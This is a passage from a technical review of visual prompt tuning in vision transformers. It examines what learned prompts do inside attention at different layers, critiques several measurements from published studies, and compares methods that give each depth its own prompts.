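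Features in DINOv2's class token suggest that some narrow categories appear in earlier layers than broad ones. Olson and colleagues found that most features at layer 24 of 40 responded either to a single class or to many dissimilar ones, and that features for whole groups became more common only in later layers. In their discussion, they say that early layers match the hierarchy better, but this contradicts their own results, in which the early class token contains almost no information about the image.

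In their brain-recording experiment, Du and colleagues also found that the share of retrieved images from the correct one of six broad categories, such as animals or vehicles, increased up to the final layer, while accuracy at finding the exact image peaked in the middle. For an ostrich, the middle layer retrieved the correct photograph first, followed by a crib and a table, which also have thin legs. The final layer retrieved mostly other animals. Picking out one photograph is narrower than naming a species, so this pattern is the reverse of a broad-first order. But the result also depends on what the brain recordings contain, and the loss of visual detail in late layers would produce it whatever happened to category information.

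The Granny Smith example, however, does go from round fruit to one variety of apple. It is still an open question whether broad labels generally become readable before narrow ones in vision transformers.

### What the pretraining method changes

*From Colors to Classes* finds the progression from colours to objects in all four models it studies, but the mix of features differs. Almost half of MAE's labelled neurons in the middle layers respond to textures and materials. In CLIP's late layers, about a quarter of the labelled neurons respond to activities such as golf or cooking, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing.

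In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) used feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image until it activates a chosen feature as strongly as possible. Features in ViTs trained as classifiers detected single objects or common backgrounds, while deep CLIP features responded to objects from recognisable conceptual groups. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO on the same images with the same architecture. CLIP's embeddings captured more about object categories and text, while DINO's responded more to colour and style. Pretraining can therefore change how abstract a model's features are without any change in depth.

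It also affects when class information appears. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) labelled each patch of a street scene by finding the most similar patches with known labels. The table shows its results beside two other measurements. The three use different tests, so models are best compared within a column.

| Pretraining | Patch labels (12 layers) | Match between clusters and classes (12 layers) | Object recognition (models with 1 billion parameters) |
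|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Levels off near layer 8 | Jumps at layer 10 | Not tested |
| DINO | Levels off near layer 8 | Rises at layer 7 | Not tested |
| DINOv2 | Hard categories improve in layers 10–12 | Not tested | High by 60–70% of depth |
| CLIP | Not tested | Rises at layer 7 | Steep rise from 40% of depth |
| MAE | Poor | Rises at layer 7 | High by 60–70% of depth |
| Source | *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* | Vielhaben and colleagues | Karki and colleagues |

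DINOv2's late improvement can be very large. For buses, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 0.059 at layer 9 to 0.729 at layer 12. Someone who studied only the first nine layers would conclude that DINOv2 hardly represents buses.

In the supervised model, a patch may resemble other patches of the same object by layer 8, even though the clusters don't match ImageNet's classes until layer 10. Vielhaben and colleagues also found that this model's concepts at layer 11 were less organised by meaning than those of the other three models. They suggest that training on labels may push similar classes apart to avoid confusion.

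The most useful layer also depends on the images and the task. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared ViTs with different pretraining and found that their best layers differed between local and global tasks. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues trained nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision models and 18 datasets. The final layer was most often the best, but earlier layers did better on some datasets, such as sketches from the game Quickdraw. For probes trained on clean photographs, the best layer moved earlier as the test photographs became more corrupted.

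*Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers* (Ciernik, Morik and colleagues), a similar study of nine ViTs, found that combining information from all layers helped most on satellite and medical images. People often adapt models to unusual images like these, so a ranking of layers based on ImageNet may not apply to their task.

Odonnat and colleagues also show that what a layer encodes depends on which of its vectors is probed. Probes worked best on the values between the two halves of the MLP for 65% of model-dataset pairs, and on the layer's final output for only 6%. The two labelling studies also differ in this way, because *From Colors to Classes* labels what each MLP adds, while the sparse autoencoders describe the running total in the residual stream. Colour could remain in that total long after the MLPs have stopped adding it.

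### From patch tokens to prompts

These studies mostly describe patch tokens and class tokens, so the trends they report may not hold for prompts. Tokens in the same layer can contain very different information. Olson and colleagues trained a linear probe on the class token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers, and the probes from early layers were almost useless for classifying images. The class token starts as the same vector for every image and has to collect image information through attention, while patch tokens contain that information from the start. In this respect, a learned prompt is more like the class token than a patch token.

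What a token encodes also depends on how pretraining used it. Raghu and colleagues compared ViTs that classify from the class token with ViTs that classify from the average of the tokens. In the class-token models, probes on individual patch tokens did very poorly. In the averaging models, a probe on the first token was also poor in early layers, but by the last layer it was almost as accurate as a probe on the average of the tokens. Prompts had no role in pretraining, so there is little reason to assume that their states change with depth as either kind of token's do.

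Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) point out in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* that a probe can also detect information the model ignores. They instead measure how closely a token at each layer matches the vectors that the model's classifier uses to represent classes. If a probe can read texture from the patch tokens at layer 9 of 12, a prompt there might use the texture, but the probe's success doesn't show that the prompt does.

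The new task may also require different features from those that usually dominate a layer. When Dorszewski and colleagues retrained three of their ViTs to recognise 200 bird species, the share of neurons labelled with colours increased. Prompts can't retrain the backbone, but they can change which of its features reach the classifier, and colour information may remain in the residual stream. So a prompt at layer 12 of 12 could help separate birds by colour, even though almost none of that layer's labelled neurons respond to colour in the unprompted model.

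## What ordinary learned prompts do inside a layer

A learned prompt acts on the image only through attention. Park and Chung (2025), in *VIPAMIN*, split this role into gathering information from the image tokens and adding something of the prompt's own to them. VPT-Shallow uses both, but VPT-Deep discards what the prompts gather.

Measurements of trained prompts give little support to the idea that an ordinary prompt represents a part such as a wing. But several of these measurements are weaker evidence than they seem because of the layer or quantity the researchers chose to measure.

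### Splitting attention into blocks

Take a single attention head and leave out layer normalisation. There are $p$ prompts and $n = 197$ image tokens, counting the classification token. Row $a$ of the attention matrix $A$ holds token $a$'s weights. Grouping the prompts ($P$) and the image tokens ($X$) divides the matrix into four blocks:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix} A_{PP} & A_{PX}\\ A_{XP} & A_{XX}\end{bmatrix}.$$

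The first letter is the token being updated and the second is where the information comes from. Multiplying by the prompts' values $V_P$ and the image tokens' values $V_X$ gives the outputs:

$$\text{output}_P = A_{PP}V_P + A_{PX}V_X,\qquad \text{output}_X = A_{XP}V_P + A_{XX}V_X .$$

Through the term $A_{PX}V_X$, each prompt gathers a weighted average of values from the image. The term $A_{XP}V_P$ adds the prompts' values to the image tokens, and Park and Chung call this a bias.

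The last term, $A_{XX}V_X$, is the attention that the image tokens would have paid to each other anyway, scaled down. Each row of weights has to sum to one, so if token $a$ gives the prompts a total weight of $\alpha_a$, only $1-\alpha_a$ is left for the image. The prompts enlarge the denominator of the softmax but don't change the scores between image tokens, so the remaining weight is shared out in the same proportions as before. If $o_a$ is the output that token $a$ would have had without prompts, then

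$$\text{output}_a=(1-\alpha_a)\,o_a+\sum_{j=1}^{p}A_{aj}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_a=\sum_{j=1}^{p}A_{aj}.$$

In an invented example, an image has two patches, wing and sky, with values (4, 0) and (0, 4), and there is one prompt with value (0, 5). For the wing patch, the exponentiated scores are 3 for itself, 1 for the sky and 1 for the prompt. Its attention weights are 3/4 and 1/4 without the prompt, and 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 with it. For the sky patch, the exponentiated scores are 1 for each patch and 2 for the prompt.

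| Token being updated | Output without the prompt | Weights on wing, sky, prompt | Output with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing patch | (3, 1) | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | (2.4, 1.8) |
| Sky patch | (2, 2) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | (1, 3.5) |
| Prompt | None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | (2, 2.2) |

The wing patch still gives itself three times as much weight as it gives the sky. Its old output shrinks from (3, 1) to (2.4, 0.8), and the prompt adds (0, 1). The sky patch matches the prompt better, so its old output halves and the prompt adds (0, 2.5). Both additions are multiples of the same vector. The prompt's output, in the last row, is a mixture of the wing's value, the sky's value and its own.

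Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisit Visual Prompt Tuning* that a VPT prompt's value is also the same for every image, and that only its weight varies. (In VPT-Shallow, this is true only at layer 1.) They suspect that the fixed value limits VPT's performance. Their method instead computes prompts from each image. With 1% of the training data from a dog-breed dataset, it reached 60.1% accuracy, compared with 3.6% for VPT.

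In each attention head, a learned prompt works as a key paired with a value. The key determines which tokens the prompt affects and how strongly, and the value determines what the prompt adds to them. A prompt for wings would need a key that matches wing patches better than other patches, and a value that is useful when added to them. Each head derives its own key and value from the prompt, so one prompt can affect wing patches in one head and sky patches in another.

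*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) derives the same scaling and added bias for language models. It also disputes the common view that such added vectors cannot change a model's attention pattern, and reports large changes that grew with the number of vectors. Both positions are consistent with the equation, because a prompt keeps the proportions of the image tokens' weights on each other within one layer but alters the tokens themselves, which gives them different queries and keys in the next layer. A prompt at layer 3 can therefore change which patches attend to which at layer 4, though not at layer 3 itself.

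### What VPT-Deep throws away

In VPT-Shallow, a prompt keeps the information it gathers, and later layers can pass it back to the image tokens. VPT-Deep replaces the prompts before the next layer, so this information is lost. It can't reach the image tokens within the same layer either, because they use the values the prompts had on entry. In *CVPT*, Huang, Mao and colleagues (2024) removed the prompts straight after self-attention and got the same results.

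A VPT-Deep prompt can therefore only alter the image tokens by a fixed vector, with a weight that depends on how well each token matches the prompt's key. It can't collect evidence of a wing from a photograph and pass it on.

In VPT-Deep, the attention weights from a prompt to the patches, $A_{PX}$, have no effect on the prediction, so training does nothing to make them meaningful, even though they are a natural choice for an attention map. The weights from the patches to the prompts, $A_{XP}$, do affect the prediction, and they can look quite different from $A_{PX}$ because queries and keys come from different learned projections.

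A result from language models fits this account. *All You Need is One* (2025) found that when new prompts were inserted at every layer of T5-Base, they attended mostly to one another and little to the input text. The paper treats this as a weakness and attributes it to discarding the prompts after each layer. But if nothing uses the information the prompts gather, it doesn't matter which tokens they attend to.

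### Attention entropy

Park and Chung measured how widely prompts spread their attention over the image. For prompt $j$, they rescale the weights on the image tokens to sum to one and compute the entropy:

$$H_j=-\sum_{b=1}^{n} w_{jb}\ln w_{jb},\qquad w_{jb}=\frac{A_{jb}}{\sum_{c=1}^{n}A_{jc}} .$$

The entropy ranges from 0, when all the weight is on one token, to $\ln 197 \approx 5.28$, when the weight is spread evenly.

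The model was VPT-Shallow on a ViT-B/16 pretrained with MoCo-v3, a self-supervised method that trains a network to match altered versions of the same image. They trained it on the 19 tasks of VTAB-1k, a benchmark with 1,000 training images per task that ranges from ordinary photographs to medical images and synthetic scenes. They averaged the entropy of the last layer's attention weights over all prompts and 256 images. The average was close to the maximum on every task.

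This seems to make it hard to call any of these prompts "the wing", because a prompt state that draws equally on the wing, the sky and the branch doesn't single out a part. But the same measurement gave consistently lower entropy on a backbone pretrained with labels, so the result depends on the backbone. Park and Chung suggest that pretraining with labels organises features by class, which makes meaningful regions easier to find even with a random prompt.

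Entropy also changes little when a prompt mildly prefers some patches. Suppose a wing covers 14 patches, which would receive 7% of the weight under even attention. A prompt that gave them 20% of its attention would still have 98% of the maximum entropy, and one that gave them half would have 87%. Near-maximal entropy therefore rules out a tight focus on the wing, but a prompt could still favour the wing almost threefold.

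The choice of layer is a bigger problem. The classifier uses only the classification token from layer 12, the last layer, so even in VPT-Shallow, what the prompts gather in that layer goes unused. Training therefore doesn't directly push these weights to be selective. Layers 1 to 11 would be a better test, because what the prompts gather there can still affect the prediction.

The accuracy figures also suggest that uniform attention in the last layer does little harm. Park and Chung ordered the tasks by their apparent similarity to the pretraining data. On the most similar 30%, VPT was on average 7.6% more accurate than full retraining in relative terms, and on the least similar 30% it was 34.6% less accurate. Entropy was near its maximum in both groups.

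### Projection energy

Park and Chung's other measurement concerns what prompts add to the image tokens. It asks whether the prompts' values contain anything that the layer's attention doesn't already produce. Let $O$ hold the outputs $o_a$ that the image tokens would have without prompts. These vectors span a subspace, meaning the set of all vectors that one can make by scaling and adding them. With $\Pi$ as the projection onto that subspace,

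$$\mathrm{Energy}=\frac{\lVert \Pi V_P^{\top}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert V_P^{\top}\rVert_F^2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries. An energy of 1 means that the prompt values lie entirely inside the subspace, and 0 means that they are perpendicular to it.

In the wing-and-sky example, the outputs (3, 1) and (2, 2) span the whole plane, so any prompt would score 1. Scores can be lower in ViT-B because the 197 outputs span at most 197 of 768 dimensions. A vector in a random direction would score about 0.26 at most.

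They tracked this energy for the prompts entering layer 1 while training on the task that looked least like the pretraining data, locating a simple shape in a synthetic picture. It converged to nearly 1. They repeated the analysis on VPT-Deep, where the prompts at layer 1 again ended up inside the subspace but those at later layers did not.

A prompt with high energy may still have meaning. A value inside the subspace could match the output of a wing patch or be an arbitrary blend of all 197 outputs, and both would score 1. High energy does make it unlikely that the prompt introduces a concept the backbone didn't have. At layer 1, the outputs are mixtures of patches that the network has barely processed, so a blend of them might represent a colour or a simple pattern but is unlikely to represent a whole wing.

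Park and Chung's results suggest that the lack of new directions limits accuracy only slightly, although they regard it as a failure. Ordinary VPT-Shallow averaged 57.9% over the VTAB tasks on MoCo-v3. Starting the prompts as randomly sampled patch tokens raised this to 68.3%, and starting them as averages of similar patch tokens raised it to about 69.4%. Mixing in a component perpendicular to the subspace brought it to 69.9%. Almost all the improvement came from giving the prompts content the backbone already had. The perpendicular component helped most on the specialised tasks, such as medical and satellite images, where it added 1.3 points.

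### Shallow prompts stagnate and deep prompts oscillate

Prompts at different depths don't train equally well. In *Visual Prompt-Agnostic Evolution*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded the size of the gradient, which determines how training changes each prompt, at every layer of VPT. In layers 1–4 of 12, the gradients rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, and the prompts stayed close to their initial values. After that, the gradients in layers 9–12 began to fluctuate widely.

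They offer two explanations. First, the error signal weakens as it passes back through many frozen layers to the shallow prompts, and the deep prompts then keep adjusting to compensate. Second, the prompts' starting values are unrelated to the task, so the early updates mostly fit the prompts to the backbone.

If shallow prompts stay near their random starting values, they hold little learned content, and labelling them would mostly mean labelling noise. This would seriously weaken any comparison across depth. For example, if prompts at layer 2 matched scattered specks and prompts at layer 11 matched whole birds, someone might conclude that prompts run from fine to coarse, when the difference could be that the layer 2 prompts had hardly trained. The swings in the deep layers also mean that a deep prompt's apparent meaning might depend on when training stopped.

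This evidence is somewhat indirect. A gradient could also surge and then shrink because the prompt quickly reached a good value, so the distance each prompt moved would be a better measure. The early surge shows that the error signal can reach the shallow layers, at least at first.

The projection energy result also conflicts somewhat with the stagnation account. A random prompt at layer 1 should lie mostly outside the subspace of existing outputs, so an energy that converges to 1 suggests that the prompt moved far. The two papers used different tasks and settings, and the early surge may have been enough to move the layer 1 prompts. Layers 2–4, where Park and Chung saw no such convergence, fit the stagnation account better.

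Wang, Fan and colleagues also compared whole sets of prompts across layers on an MAE backbone. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the pattern of similarities within one set of vectors matches the pattern within another. In ordinary VPT, large blocks of layers had highly similar prompts, with little structure related to depth. This result needs a baseline before it can count against a progression from fine to coarse. If each prompt is one data point, the standard formula gives about 0.94 out of 1 for two independent sets of fifty random vectors of width 768. High similarity could therefore be another sign that the prompts barely changed during training.

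Their remedy initializes the prompts from image features useful for the task and trains one linear map to link each layer's prompts to the next. For VPT, it raised average accuracy on the VTAB tasks from 72.0% to 74.8%. Using only the better starting values gave 74.0%, and using only the link between layers gave 74.4%, which fits both explanations of the problem. With the remedy, the similarity between layers declined smoothly with distance, but the added link trains the prompts to behave this way.

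Other work supports the view that ordinary prompts fall short because they are hard to train. In *Attention to the Burstiness in Visual Prompt Tuning!*, Wang, Duan and Kong (2025) found that a few of the numbers that multiply a prompt in the attention formula are extremely large. When they rescaled these numbers to be more even before training the prompts, accuracy on the CUB bird dataset rose from 42.2% to 77.5%. The final prompts enter the network the same way VPT's do, so prompts can evidently hold much more useful content than ordinary training gives them.

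### Mutual information with patch tokens

An earlier finding seems to show the opposite. *Revisiting the Power of Prompt for Visual Tuning* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that prompts come to share more information with patch tokens during training. The experiments used a ViT-B pretrained as a masked autoencoder and four datasets: birds, everyday objects, tissue samples and synthetic scenes for counting objects.

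To get the measure, they take the dot product of each prompt $p_k$ with each patch token $e_j$ entering the same layer. A sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, and dividing by the total turns the whole table into a probability distribution:

$$\pi_{kj}=\frac{\sigma(p_k\cdot e_j)}{\sum_{k',j'}\sigma(p_{k'}\cdot e_{j'})},\qquad \mathrm{NMI}=\frac{2\,I(P;E)}{H(P)+H(E)} .$$

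Here $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the patch from the prompt when a pair is drawn from $\pi$. The entropies $H$ of the prompts and patches rescale it to between 0 and 1. With two prompts and two patches, the result is 0 if every pair matches equally well and 1 if each prompt matches only one patch, different from the other prompt's.

The normalised mutual information rose during training on all four datasets. Wang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the prompts' distribution gradually converges towards that of the patch tokens. Xiao and colleagues repeat this interpretation in their survey and add that effective prompts build stronger correlations with the patches instead of learning independent representations.

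The measure doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it detects selective matching rather than resemblance. If all the prompts were copies of a single patch token, they would resemble the patches perfectly, but every prompt would match the same patches and the score would be 0. The score can also rise from longer prompt vectors alone. Short prompt vectors have dot products near 0, which the sigmoid turns into values near 0.5 for every pair. Lengthening the same vectors pushes those values towards 0 or 1, so the differences between pairs grow even though no prompt has changed direction.

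More selective matching does not necessarily contradict near-uniform attention, because the two results measure different things. The mutual information is computed from raw dot products, while attention first passes the vectors through the backbone's query and key maps. The mutual information result is also a rise during training, which could end at a low level, whereas the attention entropy is a level measured after training. The backbones differ too, and the entropy comes only from the last layer.

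The rise is easier to reconcile with stagnation in the shallow layers. The paper presents one trend for each dataset, and the deep prompts alone could produce it. The early surge of gradients might also explain some of the rise, if the first updates mostly fit the prompts to the backbone. A prompt whose value moves into the span of existing outputs also moves towards what the image tokens already contain.

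The finding led Wang, Cheng and colleagues to initialize prompts with patch tokens, an idea Park and Chung later built on. On the bird dataset with the masked autoencoder, this raised VPT-Deep's accuracy from 68.3% to about 80%. Finding representative tokens by clustering took 27 days of computing and gave 79.9%, while picking tokens at random took under a minute and gave 80.1%. It apparently doesn't matter much whether each prompt starts as a summary of similar patches or as a random patch token from a training image.

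### Whether prompts have content of their own

Huang and colleagues argue most strongly against reading prompts as concepts. They compare prompts with certain tokens in language models and in DINOv2 that attract unusually high attention. They argue that those tokens carry meaning because they belong to the original input, while prompts are artificial additions that do not "inherently possess semantic meaning" and only tune the network indirectly.

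Their main evidence is how much attention the prompts receive. They measured the classification token's attention to all other tokens, using between 1 and 196 prompts. With 196 prompts, equal to the number of patches, the prompts received over 80% of the weight. By the block equation, the patches then contribute less than a fifth as much as usual. Huang and colleagues therefore move the prompts into a separate attention step, which keeps the added bias without weakening the attention between image tokens. This improved average accuracy on VTAB by more than 4 points over VPT.

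The improvement suggests that the scaling is mostly a harmful side effect, but it doesn't show what the prompts mean. A large share of attention shows that prompts have a strong influence, but they could have that influence without representing a recognisable concept. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer-Wise Information Allocation for Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, likewise observe that prompts can change a layer's representations a great deal without making the classes easier to tell apart. Removing the prompts after self-attention leaves the results unchanged, but this is uninformative because the prompts have already added their values to the image tokens by then.

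Huang and colleagues are right that a randomly initialised prompt has no meaning at the start, but they didn't examine trained prompts to see whether they acquire one. Wang, Cheng and colleagues showed that a prompt's content can matter even when the prompt isn't trained. They froze the prompts at their starting values and trained only the classifier. On the bird dataset with the masked autoencoder, accuracy was 25.3% with random prompts, 37.8% with randomly chosen patch tokens and 39.2% with cluster centres. With a backbone pretrained on labels, the figures were 81.6%, 84.2% and 85.1%.

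These prompts were useful because they came from real images. Prompts made from another task's images worked less well, which suggests that the prompts carry content specific to a dataset. This does not show that any single prompt represents a wing, since even randomly drawn patch tokens gave most of the benefit.

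## Which layers need prompts, and methods that give each depth a role

Several groups have tested which layers gain most from prompts, and others have built methods that treat early and late layers differently. Almost all of this work measures accuracy, which is indirect evidence of what the prompts represent. Because each layer has its own key and value projections, separate prompts for each layer could improve accuracy even if they all served the same function.

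### Prompting more layers, or earlier ones

Jia and colleagues varied which of the 12 layers in a supervised ViT-B received prompts, and chose the best number of prompts for each arrangement on validation data. Accuracy generally rose as they added layers starting from the input. It was lower when they started from the output, so they concluded that prompts matter more at early layers than at late ones. IVPT, by contrast, uses prompts only in the last four layers. Prompting every layer helped most on tasks involving geometry, such as counting objects, where VPT-Shallow averaged 47.0% and VPT-Deep 55.0%. On natural photographs, the figures were 76.8% and 78.5%.

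Early prompts may matter more simply because they have more chances to affect the prediction. A prompt at layer 1 can alter the classification token and all 196 patch tokens, and 11 more layers then process the changes. After layer 12, the classifier uses only the classification token, so changes that layer 12's prompts make to the patch tokens don't affect the prediction. This difference would exist whatever the prompts represented. It might also explain why early layers can matter more even if their prompts stay close to their starting values, as Wang, Fan and colleagues suggest.

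Prompting more layers doesn't improve accuracy on every backbone. With the masked autoencoder, VPT-Shallow beat VPT-Deep on all three groups of VTAB tasks. With a Swin transformer, it also beat VPT-Deep on natural photographs (79.9% against 76.8%). Li and colleagues also found that accuracy with ordinary VPT didn't rise steadily as they prompted more layers.

### One set of prompts for every layer

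The shared set of prompts that Jia and colleagues inserted at all 12 layers did slightly better than separate sets, even though it had far fewer numbers to learn. It contained 65 prompts on average, against 61 per layer in the ordinary version, or about an eleventh as many in total. (The parameter totals in the paper are nearly equal because they count every layer's copy.)

Another version used different vectors at different layers but made all the prompts within a layer identical. It did worse than ordinary VPT-Deep, and about as well as a single prompt per layer or slightly better. This makes sense, because $p$ copies of a prompt with attention score $s$ contribute

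$$p\,e^{s}v = e^{s+\ln p}\,v,$$

which is the same as one prompt with a higher score. Variety within a layer therefore seems to matter more than variety between layers.

A less-noticed test by Jia and colleagues bears more directly on what prompts mean. They initialized the prompts with the average classification token for each class, usually taken from the last layer. They also tried giving each layer's prompts the class averages from that same layer, which should have helped if prompts worked best with content suited to their depth. This did no better than using last-layer averages everywhere, and in some cases the alternatives they tried were much worse. Neither approach beat random initialization overall.

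However, training may overwrite the starting values, and the classification token contains little information about the image in early layers. So the test is some evidence that depth-specific content isn't needed, but it doesn't rule out that prompts learn such content on their own.

### Self-supervised backbones favour later layers

By contrast, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Visual Prompt Tuning for Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, found that inserting prompts at a later layer instead of the first improved classification in models pretrained without labels, using MAE and MoCo-v3. Finding the best layer for each task took a lot of computation, so they developed Gated Prompt Tuning. It inserts one set of prompts and learns a gate for each layer that controls how much that layer changes the prompts.

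Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models*, list its accuracy beside other methods on VTAB:

| Method | MAE: natural / specialised / structured | MoCo-v3: natural / specialised / structured |
|---|---|---|
| VPT-Shallow | 40.0 / 69.7 / 27.5% | 67.3 / 82.3 / 37.6% |
| VPT-Deep | 36.0 / 60.6 / 26.6% | 70.3 / 83.0 / 42.4% |
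| Gated Prompt Tuning | 47.6 / 76.9 / 36.8% | 74.8 / 83.4 / 49.1% |
| Full retraining | 59.3 / 79.7 / 53.8% | 72.0 / 84.7 / 52.0% |

Gated Prompt Tuning trains about as many parameters as VPT-Shallow, so extra capacity can't explain its advantage. But it gave little benefit over VPT in *Visual Prompting Reimagined* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used a larger ViT pretrained on ImageNet. The two methods scored the same on fine-grained tasks (86.3%) and nearly the same on VTAB (89.1% for Gated Prompt Tuning, 89.2% for VPT). Gated Prompt Tuning scored one point higher on a third group of datasets.

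The reversal between backbones makes it hard to infer what prompts represent from where they work best. *From Colors to Classes* found that features progress from colours to objects in both a supervised ViT and an MAE. If the kind of feature at each depth determined where prompts help, they should help at similar layers in both models. Yoo and colleagues compared the accuracy of different insertion points, which shows where prompts are useful but not what they represent.

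### Prompting a single layer

Zhang and colleagues studied layer preference by adapting one layer at a time. Their "activation prompt" isn't an extra token. It is a learned array $\delta^{(l)}$ that they add to the output of layer $l$:

$$g(z^{(l)},\delta^{(l)})=z^{(l)}+\delta^{(l)}.$$

On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, convolutional networks did best with the array in a deep layer, while vision transformers did best with it in a shallow layer. CLIP and Swin also did better with shallow layers. For their main experiments on ViT-L/16, Zhang and colleagues chose the third of its 24 layers. Adapting this one layer gave results close to VPT's, with 85.3% against 86.3% on fine-grained tasks and 90.3% against 89.2% on VTAB. A model can therefore adapt well without a separate role for every depth.

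One argument is that activation prompts work best where features are "global". In ViT-L/16, the average attention distance falls from layer 1 to layer 12 and rises slightly after layer 15, roughly following the accuracy curve. Early features can still describe single patches, because attention distance measures only where information comes from.

Their other comparison fits the explanation less well, because deep features in ResNet-101, where that network benefits most, resemble the middle layers of ViT-L/16 more than its early ones. Both comparisons also describe the backbone without the learned array, so they don't show what the array represents.

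The paper's theory gives an example of a layer preference that doesn't involve a difference in meaning. It considers a simplified two-layer transformer and images with $P$ tokens, only one of which is relevant to the label. Training needs on the order of $P$ images if the array is at layer 1, and $P^2\log P$ if it is at layer 2. In both cases, the array directs attention to the relevant token, but it has to be much larger at layer 2, where attention no longer reaches across the image as well.

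### Grouping layers with similar features

Other methods start from an assumption about what each depth does. *Semantic Hierarchical Prompt Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* assumes that shallow layers capture details such as texture and edges, and that deep layers capture more abstract features. The method, SHIP, compares the frozen backbone's features at different layers using cosine similarity. Starting at the first layer, it groups the following layers together as long as their similarity to that layer stays above a threshold, normally 0.95, and then starts a new group. Each group gets its own prompts.

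How the layers are grouped depends on the task. For object recognition tasks, the features change most in later layers, while for other tasks they change most in early ones. Prompts at layer 6 of 12 might therefore belong with the early layers on one dataset and the late layers on another.

The full method averaged 76.9% on VTAB, against 72.0% for VPT. But it has several other components, and a separate comparison on natural images shows how much the grouping contributes:

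| Arrangement of prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New prompts at every layer (VPT-Deep) | 77.8% |
| New prompts every 2 layers | 80.3% |
| New prompts every 3 layers | 80.1% |
| New prompts every 4 layers | 78.3% |
| One set carried through a single quarter of the network | 79.7, 79.8, 79.8 or 79.5%, from first quarter to last |
| New prompts for each group of similar layers | 80.8% |

Grouping by similarity gained 3.0 points over VPT-Deep, but replacing the prompts every two layers gained 2.5, so the semantic grouping accounts for at most half a point. Results were also almost the same whichever quarter of the network kept its prompts.

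Most of the gain probably comes from SHIP carrying the prompts forward within a group, so later layers can use the information they gather from the image. Jia and colleagues' sharing test instead inserted the same learned vectors afresh at each layer.

SHIP's experiments with "attribute prompts" come closer to testing what prompts represent. The method sorts training images into 200 clusters, averages the features in each, and adds mixtures of these averages to some of the prompts. The averages are meant to capture attributes such as colour, shape and object parts. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, accuracy was 75.6% with attribute prompts in only the last group of layers, 76.6% in the last two groups, 76.3% in the last three and 75.8% in the last four.

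These prompts therefore worked best fairly late in the network, even though colour is usually considered an early feature. But clustering whole images may group them by kind of object as easily as by attribute. A fair test would also keep the number of attribute prompts fixed and change only their depth.

### Different prompts or operations at different depths

*DualPrompt* (2022) gives shallower and deeper prompts different roles in continual learning, where a model learns a series of tasks and must not forget the earlier ones. In a 12-layer ViT-B/16, it places "general" prompts, which all tasks share, at layers 1–2 and a separate set for each task at layers 3–5, on the assumption that shallower layers are better suited to what the tasks have in common. On a sequence of tasks made from ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, it reached about 68% accuracy,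 compared with about 62% for an earlier method that used prompts only at the input.

That comparison doesn't isolate depth, because the two methods also differ in how they organise and attach prompts. The search used to choose the layers is more informative, because it tested the two kinds of prompt at different layers. But "general" and "task-specific" describe which tasks train a prompt, so a general prompt could represent a texture or a whole object. Both kinds of prompt are also in the first half of the network, so the result provides little evidence about layers 6–12.

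Xiao and colleagues let each layer choose how its prompts act on the image tokens. They expected no single operation to suit every layer, and offered four:

| Operation | Effect on the image tokens | Time per layer | Favoured depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds a rescaled average of the prompts to every token | 0.02 ms | Early |
| Affine | Scales and shifts each coordinate, using the same average | 0.04 ms | Late |
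| Concatenation | Mixes prompts and tokens with weights that are the same for every image | 0.12 ms | Early |
| Cross-attention | Adds prompt values to each token, weighted by how well they match it | 0.35 ms | Late |

During training, each layer uses a weighted mixture of all four operations, with weights $\pi=\mathrm{softmax}(\alpha/\tau)$. The method adjusts the preferences $\alpha$ to reduce errors on validation data and gradually lowers $\tau$ to favour one operation. It then keeps only the operation with the largest weight in each layer. Addition and concatenation receive 69% of the weight in layers 1–4 of 12, while affine and cross-attention receive 73% in layers 9–12. The chosen operation was the same across three runs at 9 or 10 of the 12 layers.

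Averaged over the three groups of VTAB tasks, the search scored 3.0 points higher than the best single operation, which was cross-attention used at every layer. The paper also reports a gain of 7.58 points over VPT-Deep, but it compares the search's average over the three groups with VPT-Deep's average over the 19 tasks. The gain is about 5 points when both are averaged over the groups.

Speed explains some of the choices, because the search penalises slow operations. When the researchers removed the penalty on a bird dataset, the method chose more cross-attention and accuracy barely changed (91.3% against 91.4%). But affine is faster than concatenation, so the penalty can't explain the whole pattern.

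They come closest to testing what the prompts mean when they compare these choices with estimates of how much information the classification token at each layer carries about the label. Layers where it carried more were more likely to use cross-attention, with an average correlation of 0.53. These estimates describe the image representation, though, and the prompts might represent anything that improves it. Where a layer uses addition, only the average of the prompts reaches the image tokens, so individual prompts have no separate effects and it would make little sense to ask whether one stands for a speckle and another for a wing.

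### Training objectives that change with depth

Prompted Information Bottlenecks (PIB), the method of Li and colleagues, assumes that early layers should keep local evidence and later layers should discard irrelevant detail. It adds two penalties at each layer. The first, called compression, is high when different coordinates of the token vectors are correlated. The second, called sufficiency, is high when images of the same class are far apart compared with the distances between classes. Early layers give more weight to sufficiency, and late layers to compression. A further penalty discourages a combined score $q_l$, which is lower when the balance is better, from getting much worse between one layer and the next:

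$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{path}}=\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\max(0,\;q_{l+1}-q_l-\delta_l).$$

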